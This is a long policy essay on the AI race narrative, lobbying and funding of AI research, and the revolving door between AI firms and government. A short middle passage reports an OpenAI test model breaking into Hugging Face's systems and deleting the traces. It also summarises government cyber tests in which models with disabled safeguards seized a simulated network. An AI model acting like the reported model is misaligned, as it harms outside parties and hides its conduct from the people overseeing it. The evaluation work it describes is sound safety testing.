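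DeepSeek wants customers and American developers want government help, so both benefit if the gap between Chinese and American models looks small. That is a reason to give extra weight to the acknowledgment by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, at Fudan University in Shanghai, that Chinese models still trail the best American ones. The size of the gap matters for the claim that "regulation lets China win", since a one-month delay for safety testing would use up an eighth of the American lead on CAISI's estimate and up to half of it on Graylin's.

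### Fiction, or a race that could start

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge makes the fullest case against the race narrative in "The Most Dangerous Fiction". The title of a related article by Ó hÉigeartaigh sums up the view: *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a long statement of the same case, which starts by noting that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. On this account, the people who talk most about racing are in the West, many of them stand to profit, and the companies racing to AGI are mostly American firms trying to beat one another.

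*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) disputes a different part of the narrative, the idea that the winner stays ahead. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet. DeepSeek matched the approach within four months, apparently because o1 had shown that it worked. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories and manufacturing know-how that are hard to copy. This exception helps supporters of export controls, since chips are what they want to restrict.

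The best case for taking the race seriously holds even if China isn't racing today. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up to AGI" and then compete in earnest. Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* in January 2025 that the United States should tighten its chip controls while it still had the advantage. A rival's intentions can change in a month, but a chip industry takes many years to build, so a cautious government plans for what the rival could do. If AI systems begin to improve themselves, even a short lead might grow quickly. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect returns to diminish and shortages of hardware and electricity to hold the leader back.

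Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead makes everyone safer, because the leader can "cash in" some of it to spend longer on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises several objections. Aschenbrenner did not explain how the United States would reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, or how it would then make China accept its safety rules. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home. And a government has to want to use its lead for safety, but the Trump administration has shown little sign of wanting to.

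The evidence fits a narrower claim than companies usually make. China is a strong competitor, some months behind, and its government could decide to race for superintelligence but does not appear to have done so. That may justify keeping a lead in chips as insurance, but it does much less to justify dropping safety rules on the grounds that China is already racing.

### Can believing in a race start one?

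Arbel and Tokson borrow the word "hyperstition" for a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. If the US spends more because it thinks China is racing, China sees the spending as hostile and responds, and the US takes the response as proof that China is racing. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2025) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race would defeat its own purpose, because if superintelligence did provide decisive military power, a rival would have strong reason to attack before the leader built it.

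There are some signs of the effect. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Sam Altman had attributed that sort of programme to China seven years earlier. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the first line of Trump's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

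But that is one person's account, and although the prediction is plausible, events have not yet confirmed it. Eight months after the Action Plan, China's Five-Year Plan still mentioned only exploring paths to general AI. In November 2026 Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI.

### Are warnings of catastrophe marketing?

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a product's inflated claims but treats them as a reason for fear instead of excitement. Vinsel was writing about academics and journalists, but the idea fits companies too. A firm that warns that its model could end civilisation is also telling investors that the model is extraordinarily powerful. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) develops this into a theory of how stories about AGI attract investment and help private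 companies shape policy. Other critiques, such as Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, object that such talk distracts regulators from harms that AI is already causing.

In *How Dangerous Could AI Really Be?*, Fang (2026) reports that the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, joked that listening to AI developers describe the danger of AI is like listening to an air-conditioner salesman describe global warming. But global warming is real, so the salesman's motive is a reason to check his claim with somebody else, not to dismiss it. Companies can also profit from denying danger. Fang notes that Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg called the dangers exaggerated and opposed slowing down, and both ran companies that would have lost money from a slowdown.

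In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had written that he was both optimistic about the technology and deeply afraid of it, and that companies should tell the public more about what they see. Sacks said Anthropic was to blame for a rush of state laws that hurt start-ups. That fits the record poorly, because SB 53, a California safety-disclosure law that Anthropic had backed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But the law also added little burden for Anthropic, which already published much of what it required.

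A later attack came from people who mostly do not doubt the danger. In November 2026 the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organisers cited the company's decision that February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. A gap between a company's words and its conduct is evidence about its sincerity. Anthropic usually replies that others will build the technology anyway, so careful developers should be at the front. That may be true, but the same argument would justify almost anything a profitable company wanted to do.

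People with nothing to sell have raised the same alarm. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which 40% saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Many of the experts who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction worked outside the industry. So companies did not invent the worry, but a survey of opinion cannot show that it is justified.

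### How much should a warning change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real before anyone speaks, *t* the probability that a company would warn of it if it were real, and *f* the probability that the company would give the same warning if it were not. After the warning, the probability that the danger is real becomes:

P(real | warning) = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

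Suppose an outsider starts at 20%. A company that profits from alarm would issue the warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real, and with probability 0.6 if it were not:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

The warning has barely moved the estimate. Now suppose the company instead admits something that hurts it, for instance that its own safeguards failed. It might do so with probability 0.5 if this were true, but only 0.05 if it were false:

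(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71%

A company is less likely to make an admission than a warning, even when both are true. The admission is still far better evidence, because a company would almost never make a false one.

The disagreement between Sacks and Anthropic is largely about the value of *f*. If Anthropic would be just as likely to issue its warnings if they were false, *f* equals *t* and the outsider's estimate should stay at 20%. If it would rarely issue false warnings, with *f* at 0.2, the warning raises the estimate to 53%.

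With the original numbers, silence from a company that usually warns lowers the estimate from 20% to about 6%. Repeated warnings from one company with one motive add little because they aren't independent. Five independent warnings, each as weak as the one above, would raise the estimate to 65%, but five from the same company should leave it much closer to 27%.

### Five tests

Nobody knows the true value of *f* for a given company, but an outsider can look for signs that it is low:

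- Does the warning cost the speaker anything, such as sales, freedom or reputation?
- Is it specific enough that events could prove it wrong?
- Can people outside the company replicate the evidence?
- Does it match what the speaker says and does in private?
- Did the speaker's earlier warnings come true?

Sam Altman's 2017 claim to US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" looks more like a sales pitch than a warning. Transformer takes the story from *The New Yorker*, so it is a second-hand account of a private conversation. Altman gave up nothing by making the claim, and he asked for money along with it. The claim was fairly specific, since a project on that scale needs sites, staff and a budget that spies could look for. The officials were better placed than almost anyone to check it, and one of them dismissed it as a sales pitch. It is unclear from the story whether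 Altman believed what he said.

Nine years later, the public evidence is against the claim. China's leading models have come from competing private firms, and Graylin writes that neither government had much idea what DeepSeek was doing before January 2025. A well-hidden project could have escaped notice, but that is true of any secret programme, and the "missile gap" with the Soviet Union also seemed more believable because of what Americans could not see.

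OpenAI's 2026 claim about its own models' hacking ability holds up much better. The company rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk. The rating advertised the models' skill, but it also put some burden on OpenAI, because the company's safety framework ties higher ratings to stronger safeguards. It was specific enough that a test could have shown it to be wrong, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it. In December 2026 the institute reported that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute said the result supported the "Critical" rating.

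The test had limits. The institute turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

OpenAI's private experience also matches its public claim. In summer 2026 a model in one of its internal tests broke into Hugging Face's systems and deleted the traces. Fang writes that OpenAI learnt of this from Hugging Face, so OpenAI can hardly have staged it as publicity. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport blames reckless experiments in which OpenAI added dangerous features to ordinary agent software and removed restrictions. If Newport is right, the break-in is weaker evidence about the model itself, but the institute's tests do not depend on that incident.

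OpenAI's record of earlier warnings is mixed. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared malicious use. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The outside test should still shift an outsider's belief much more than OpenAI's word does. Suppose the institute's trial would succeed with probability 0.8 if the models were as capable as OpenAI said, and 0.1 if they were not. An outsider whose confidence had risen from 20% to 27% on OpenAI's word alone would be at 75% after a successful trial. That figure applies only to the models' ability to break into a network. The trial did not test how often they would get past people actively defending one.

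## How does company money reach the people who study and advise on AI policy?

Officials seldom judge claims about AI on their own. They hear them from lobbyists, read them in think-tank reports and ask professors whether they are true, and AI companies or their owners pay some of the people in each group. Critics call the result epistemic capture, meaning industry influence over the research, expertise and reporting that policy relies on. Lobbying money is much easier to trace than the rest because American law requires companies to report it. The rules for think tanks and universities are looser, and some political non-profits can keep their donors secret.

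### Direct lobbying

The broadest count of AI lobbyists comes from Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched lobbying reports filed with the House of Representatives for phrases such as "artificial intelligence" and "data centers". They found that the number of people lobbying on AI rose from 1,332 in 2022 (11% of all federal lobbyists) to 3,570 in 2025 (26%). Because one lobbyist can work for several clients, they also counted lobbyist-client pairs, which rose from 1,672 to 6,110. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 2025 pairs. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

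Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, from Issue One, a group that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics, reports that eight technology firms spent a total of $71 million on federal lobbying that year, including $26.3 million by Meta. Nvidia's spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to almost $5 million in 2025.

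The watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO) reported in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the latest quarter, July to September 2026. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

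Each of these counts errs in both directions:

| Source | What it counts | Why it may be too high | Why it may be too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanglis and O'Grady | People who lobbied on AI | A single mention of AI in a year is enough | Misses vaguer filings, such as "energy infrastructure" |
| Bloomberg Government | Fees paid to outside firms | Includes the whole fee when AI is one of several subjects | Leaves out companies' own staff and unregistered advisers |
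| Issue One | All lobbying by eight firms | Covers every subject | Omits Amazon and Anthropic |
| POGO | All lobbying by three firms | Covers every subject | Omits Google, Meta and Microsoft |

Spending on AI lobbying is hard to measure, largely because the law does not require lobbyists to divide their spending by subject. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) noted that Meta's filings for late 2025 covered children's online safety as well as AI and chip exports. Nobody outside the company can tell how much it spent on each.

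The totals also conflict. Oprysko's *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Government estimate of more than $53 million in AI lobbying fees for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% in a year. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government had earlier called a record for the last quarter of 2025. The two estimates must have used different methods. Similarly, POGO's figures for three companies imply that they spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, but the company figures in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) add up to only $4.4 million. Double counting might explain the gap. According to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a company's own total should already include what it paid to outside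 firms, so adding those fees counts them twice. All the sources show spending rising fast, but the level is uncertain.

Issue One's eight firms accounted for a little over 1% of federal lobbying spending in 2025, which LegiList puts at $5.33 billion. But lobbyists can achieve a good deal without much money. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (Hillier, 2026), a blog post on technology lobbying, describes them telling clients which legislators are friendly, briefing congressional staff, proposing definitions for technical terms and sometimes drafting legislation. The briefings and drafting give overworked staff free help from people who know the subject.

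Issue One concluded that the 2025 spending "paid off" and counted President Trump's December order against state AI laws among the industry's wins. The order is weak evidence that the spending worked, since the administration favoured lighter regulation anyway. The companies also spend against one another. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls among Anthropic's main subjects, and Nvidia has fought those controls for years, so POGO's total includes money from both sides of that dispute. On copyright, the record companies' trade association paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and its chairman told Bloomberg Government that the administration had moved towards its position. Groups that worry about AI risk or civil rights also lobby, but Truthout describes a stark difference in scale between their efforts and the industry's.

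### Think tanks and institutes

Much of the private money behind think-tank work on AI comes from the founders and former heads of technology companies. Eric Schmidt, who ran Google until 2011, chaired a federal commission that called for tighter limits on chipmaking equipment before the Biden administration imposed them. When the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt founded and funded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that hired the commission's executive director and continued the commission's argument that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while chairing the commission, without publicly disclosing the investments.

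Schmidt has a financial interest in the subject, but it is hard to say whether his money changed anyone's conclusions, because he funded people who already shared his outlook. He also has not always favoured racing. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote in 2025, argued against an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, is the main backer of the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments around the world on technology. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found in 2025 that Ellison's foundation had given or pledged more than £250 million to the institute. The institute has urged Britain to combine its public data for use by AI, and Ellison made a similar case to Blair on stage in Dubai that year. Oracle sells databases and cloud computing, so it could profit if governments took the advice. Former employees told Lighthouse Reports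 that the institute had promoted Oracle's interests, but the institute said it was independent of the company. The employees' testimony is better evidence of influence than a list of donors, though most of them were anonymous.

Companies also give money directly to security think tanks. The Center for a New American Security, which publishes widely on AI and China, lists technology and defence firms among its donors and reports the size of their gifts in broad ranges. Neither the United States nor Britain requires think tanks to name their donors publicly. In 2025 the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of American military policy, examined fifty leading foreign-policy think tanks and found that more than a third disclosed nothing about their donors, so readers of their reports cannot tell whether an AI company paid for the work.

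### Trade associations and front groups

Companies can lobby together through trade associations. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, which began in November 2025, includes Meta, Microsoft, Google, ExxonMobil and Andreessen Horowitz. Tanglis and O'Grady report that its stated aims include strengthening national security "in the AI race against China". OpenAI and Anthropic belong to an older association, the Data Center Coalition, although they disagree with some of its other members about regulation. These associations name their members and must report any lobbying they do, but the public cannot see which member asked for what.

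A front group is harder to recognise because it speaks as an independent group while an interested company funds or directs it. Critics apply the label to the American Edge Project, which launched in 2020 and presented itself as a coalition of small businesses, civic groups and former officials. *The Washington Post* reported in 2022 that Facebook, now Meta, was its only donor in its first year and gave $4 million. The group first campaigned against antitrust bills aimed at the largest technology firms, arguing that the bills would help China. By 2025 it was using much the same argument against state AI laws.

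The group is a "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, so it can lobby without naming its donors. Meta has acknowledged funding it, but a legislator who received a letter from a small-business owner in the coalition would have had little reason to connect it to Facebook. Nobody seems to have measured whether the group changed any votes.

Companies on both sides of the regulation debate use organisations whose networks also spend heavily on elections. According to Hillier, Build American AI is the public-education arm of a super PAC whose donors include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anthropic is a major donor to Public First Action, which favours regulation.

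### Universities

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that credited company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year covered. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. Company-funded papers were more likely to be highly cited, possibly because companies pick stronger researchers or give them more computing power.

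This method finds only money that authors declared for a particular paper. An earlier study that Gnewuch and Ruas cite looked at authors' wider finances and found that 59% of the papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Neither figure shows whether the money changed the papers' conclusions.

Concern about this funding grew after *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared technology companies with the tobacco industry. Tobacco firms had used research grants to look responsible, influence universities, steer what scientists studied and find academics who might be useful to them. Abdalla and Abdalla looked for similar patterns in computing and found that, from 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics or fairness workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had an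 organiser who worked for a large technology company or had recently done so. FAccT, a conference on the social effects of technology, had taken company sponsorship every year since it began.

Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies intended to distort research. Lawsuits revealed what the tobacco firms intended by forcing them to disclose their files, but nothing comparable has happened to AI companies. Abdalla and Abdalla also point out that Google has itself judged research by its funding, when it dismissed a critical group's work because Oracle, a rival, had paid for it.

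In 2024 seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which said that AI risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, found that five of them had company ties that the article did not mention. One was a vice-president at Meta and others had co-founded AI firms. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations but does not name those affiliations.

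Casper and colleagues also object to the argument that governments should wait for proof before regulating AI. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and compare this with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047. Companies hold much of the relevant evidence about AI, so requiring governments to wait for proof rewards companies for not disclosing it. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Casper and colleagues want governments to start with rules that reveal evidence, such as requirements to document and report risks.

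They caution against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as an agent of industry, and the case of Fei-Fei Li, one of the five authors, shows why. Li, who had co-founded the company World Labs, later co-led a report for California's governor that recommended transparency requirements for AI developers. The legislature drew on it for SB 53, the disclosure law it passed in 2025. Li should have disclosed her tie to World Labs in 2024, but her work on the report does not look like an attempt to hold off all regulation.

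### Influence without instructions

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains how companies can shape research without telling anyone what to find, using examples mostly from social media.

The simplest way is to choose whom to fund. Suppose that 100 researchers are studying whether a product does harm, and each publishes one paper a year. Thirty of them use a method that finds harm 20% of the time, and seventy use a method that finds it 80% of the time. Together they report harm in 62 papers out of 100. A company then funds only the first thirty, who can now publish three papers a year each:

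share of papers reporting harm = (90 × 0.2 + 70 × 0.8) / 160 ≈ 46%

Most papers used to report harm and now most do not, although the researchers are as honest as before. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". The effect can last long after the grant ends, because the funded researchers publish more, win promotion and review other people's work. An outsider who reads the funded papers one at a time will find nothing wrong with them.

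Companies can also influence which questions researchers ask. A sound study can still draw attention away from a company's product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Facebook, Google and Twitter supported research on "nudges" that discourage users from sharing false information, which treats users' behaviour as the problem and leaves the platform's design alone. Similarly, a think tank funded to study how America can win the AI race may produce excellent answers but has little reason to ask whether there is a race.

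The third way is to discourage criticism by controlling access to what researchers need. Most social media companies once gave researchers broad access to their data, but have since cut it back. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. In 2020 Facebook sent a New York University project a letter demanding that it stop gathering data without permission, and in 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts. AI researchers similarly depend on companies when they need early access to a model or the computing power to run it. Researchers who hope to get that access may soften their papers, and no document would record the decision.

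There is some evidence that company involvement affects how researchers interpret results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared Meta's own research on the benefits of Facebook with studies of its possible harms during the 2020 election, which outside academics carried out with Meta. In the research on benefits, Meta's researchers accepted a result if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 10% of the time. In the election studies, people who left the platform voted for Trump slightly less often. The probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was 1.5%, but the researchers adjusted it to 7.6% because they had tested many outcomes, and reported no significant effect. Such adjustments are good practice, so the election researchers may have done nothing wrong. The problem is that Meta used a looser standard in its research on benefits.

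Disclosures in papers give an incomplete picture of company funding. Meta's research website names more than a thousand people who have received its grants or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged funding from the company. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one person can write several papers or none. But the researchers also found academics who had failed to mention such ties, and they suspect that many of these academics think the ties don't matter.

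### Philanthropy by the same standard

Charitable foundations also choose whom to fund. The most prominent in AI policy is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. By POGO's count, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have together spent less than that, $37 million, on federal lobbying since the start of 2024.

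*Politico* reported in 2023 that the foundation had given the RAND Corporation more than $15 million that year, and that RAND had helped shape Biden's executive order on AI. RAND is a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. The foundation also pays for the Horizon Fellowship, which places AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

The foundation has close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and formerly led the foundation, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Critics say the foundation's grantees promote fears of catastrophe and call for rules that Anthropic can meet more easily than its smaller rivals.

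The foundation's defenders reply that it publishes its grants, that grantees reach their own conclusions, and that the rules many grantees favour would cost the leading developers money. The foundation paid to set up CSET in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, so it can hardly have taken up AI policy for Anthropic's benefit. But an honest motive then does not remove a conflict of interest that arose later.

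It also doesn't prevent selection, because a foundation that worries about catastrophic risk will tend to fund people who share the worry. The arithmetic of the 100 researchers is the same when the donor means well. The foundation can also influence which questions get studied by paying for more work on extreme risks than on, say, discrimination by AI systems. Grantees are probably less willing to criticise the foundation the more they need its money. RAND gets most of its income from the US government and could manage without the foundation's grants. A small organisation that gets most of its budget from the foundation would find it much harder to criticise its donor in public.

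The foundation is also the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in its article on the race narrative. The disclosure counts in the publication's favour, but Transformer's coverage of the foundation's grantees or their opponents still warrants more caution.

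## What happens when the same people work for AI companies and for government?

People also carry ideas between AI companies and government by changing jobs, a pattern known as the revolving door. A company's account of the danger can reach officials this way without appearing in a grant or lobbying report. People move in both directions, often through think tanks and foundations.

### How a job can shape a view of the threat

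Much of the influence probably comes from beliefs that people form honestly at work. An engineer who has watched each model outdo the last may conclude that AGI is close. A venture capitalist whose start-ups struggle with paperwork may conclude that regulation is the greater danger. Either could bring that belief into government without instructions from a former employer. Selection can produce the same pattern, since people who already fear China are more likely to take a job at a defence software firm.

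Former officials also give a company private access to government. They know which office is drafting a rule, and their old colleagues return their calls, so the company can make its case before its opponents know about the rule.

Officials who hope to work for a company later have a reason not to offend it, even if nobody has made them an offer. But that hope can also make officials stricter, because a tough enforcer may attract better offers than a lenient one.

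A department without its own specialists has to rely on companies to explain the technology. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) warned in *Technology Protection*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, that the Commerce, Treasury and State departments all lacked the technical capacity to design and enforce controls on emerging technologies. Congress had told Commerce in 2018 to identify the technologies that most needed controls, but more than two years later Commerce had not identified any.

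### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018, and it closed in October 2021. The senior Republicans and Democrats on six congressional committees chose twelve of its fifteen members, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the other three, according to its official list.

Five members, including the chair, Eric Schmidt, had led or held senior posts at large technology companies. NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios* lists the other four as Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, head of Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore, head of AI at Google Cloud. Katharina McFarland sat on the board of the defence contractor SAIC and advised Raytheon's missile business. Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist, advised Google and Lockheed Martin,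 as Inside Defense reported when he was appointed. Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, a venture fund backed by the CIA.

The vice-chair, Robert Work, was a former deputy secretary of defence with his own defence consultancy. Mignon Clyburn had been a telecommunications regulator. The remaining five came from research institutes and universities, including Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET at Georgetown.

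The commission said the United States was unprepared. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told Congress that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. They expected the U.S. government to spend hundreds of billions of dollars in the coming years.

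Nearly six years later, the best American models are still ahead, but it is hard to call the forecast wrong because it depended on trends that the US government then tried to change. The commission was also less hawkish than some of its critics suggest. Xu Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post* that it opposed cutting off all research and trade with China, and the testimony recommended talks with rivals about how AI might affect a military crisis.

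| What the commission asked for | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Tighter limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China, agreed with the Netherlands and Japan | The United States imposed them in October 2022, and the other two followed in 2023 |
| Controls on AI chips only where buyers might use them to violate human rights | The Biden administration went much further and restricted sales of advanced chips to China in general |
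| About $35 billion to revive American chipmaking | The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives |
| Non-defence AI research funding that doubled each year to reach $32 billion in 2026 | Congress came nowhere near it; a group of senators was still asking for it in 2024 |
| A White House technology council led by the vice-president | Biden did not create one |

Smaller proposals went into the annual defence acts. Representatives Elise Stefanik and Jim Langevin, who had sponsored the law that created the commission, said at a conference covered by MeriTalk that they had put many of its early recommendations into the act for 2021. A House committee adopted eleven more of their amendments for 2022 by voice vote, according to a press release on Vote Smart. The final act also required the Pentagon to report which recommendations it would follow, according to AGORA's *National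 Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*.

The commission clearly affected the details of these laws. Its effect on their direction is less certain, because the legislators who had asked for its advice were already worried about China. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* credits Schmidt and his proxies with a major role in the CHIPS Act. But members of Congress had introduced a chip subsidy bill in June 2020, nine months before the commission's final report, and a pandemic chip shortage and lobbying by chipmakers also helped the law pass. The limits on chip sales are even harder to attribute to the companies on the commission, since it never asked for controls that broad.

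### Criticism and defence of its membership

In its first year the commission received more than 100 briefings and held dozens of meetings, none open to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, sued in September 2019. A federal judge ruled that December that the commission had to release records on request, and in June 2020 that it also had to open its meetings. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an EPIC article, reports that the records included an outside presentation that framed AI policy as direct competition with China. It argues that the commissioners' companies stood to profit from the commission's recommendations. Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google did share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in December 2022, though they were the obvious bidders anyway.

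Schmidt drew the most criticism. In a letter to the defence secretary based on press reports, Senator Warren's office (2022) questioned his investments while he was chair. His venture firm had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for contracts worth "up to $950 million". That figure was a ceiling the Air Force offered to dozens of companies, so it is a poor guide to what Rebellion earned. Warren's office acknowledged that Schmidt had told the government about one of the disputed investments, in a logistics company. The public did not know because the commission withheld all 38 pages of his financial disclosure.

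Schmidt had money in China as well. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* found that in 2019 his family foundation put nearly $17 million into a fund that channeled money to Hillhouse Capital, a large investor in Chinese AI companies. An aide also asked the commission's staff to help find people for Schmidt to meet privately in China. The investment undercuts the idea that he warned about China purely for profit, since harsh measures could have cost his foundation money. It also raises doubts about how dangerous he thought those companies were. But $17 million was a small sum for Schmidt, and he may not have tracked where the fund invested it.

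In the commission's defense, legislators of both parties chose its members, and it consulted hundreds of people in companies, universities and civil society. EPIC credits the final report with proposing risk assessments for government AI and an independent auditor, but objects that the commission proposed no binding limits on the use of AI. The members best able to judge what AI could do were also likely to profit from government spending on it. Congress could have reduced this conflict of interest by appointing more specialists from universities or by requiring members to publish their investments.

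### Two administrations, two networks

| Person | Earlier work | Government post | Interests or later work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jason Matheny | CSET; the commission | White House technology adviser, 2021–22 | President of RAND from 2022 |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET | National Security Council, 2021–25 | Anthropic from 2025 |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET | White House, 2021–25, latterly as AI adviser | Johns Hopkins University |
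| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic adviser | Head of the US AI Safety Institute, 2024–25 | Anthropic from 2025 |
| David Sacks | Craft Ventures, his investment firm | White House AI and crypto adviser, December 2024 to March 2026 | Kept more than 400 holdings linked to AI |
| Sriram Krishnan | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz | White House AI adviser from 2025 | Former employer invests in AI start-ups |
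| Michael Kratsios | Thiel Capital; first Trump administration; Scale AI | Head of the White House science office from 2025 | Former employer sells to the Pentagon |
| Jacob Helberg | Adviser to Palantir's chief executive | Under secretary of state from 2025 | Palantir sells to the Pentagon |

According to Transformer, *WIRED* credited Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan, among others, with the key work on the chip controls. CSET had recommended using export controls on the "chokepoints" in China's chip supply, so the policy entered government along with people who supported it. Companies also took ideas from the network. Dario Amodei's plan for an alliance of democracies drew on a draft from RAND, where Matheny had become president. Schmidt had a separate connection to the same White House. Winters recounts a *Politico* report that Schmidt's philanthropic initiative had indirectly paid the salary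 of a science office official.

Shared beliefs explain the chip controls better than the hope of a job at an AI company does. Chhabra had studied China's growing power before he entered government, and he joined Anthropic more than two years after the controls began. Kelly's move is more awkward because, as head of the AI Safety Institute, she had signed an agreement to test Anthropic's models the year before she joined the company. There is no public evidence that she treated Anthropic better than its rivals, and OpenAI signed the same kind of agreement on the same day.

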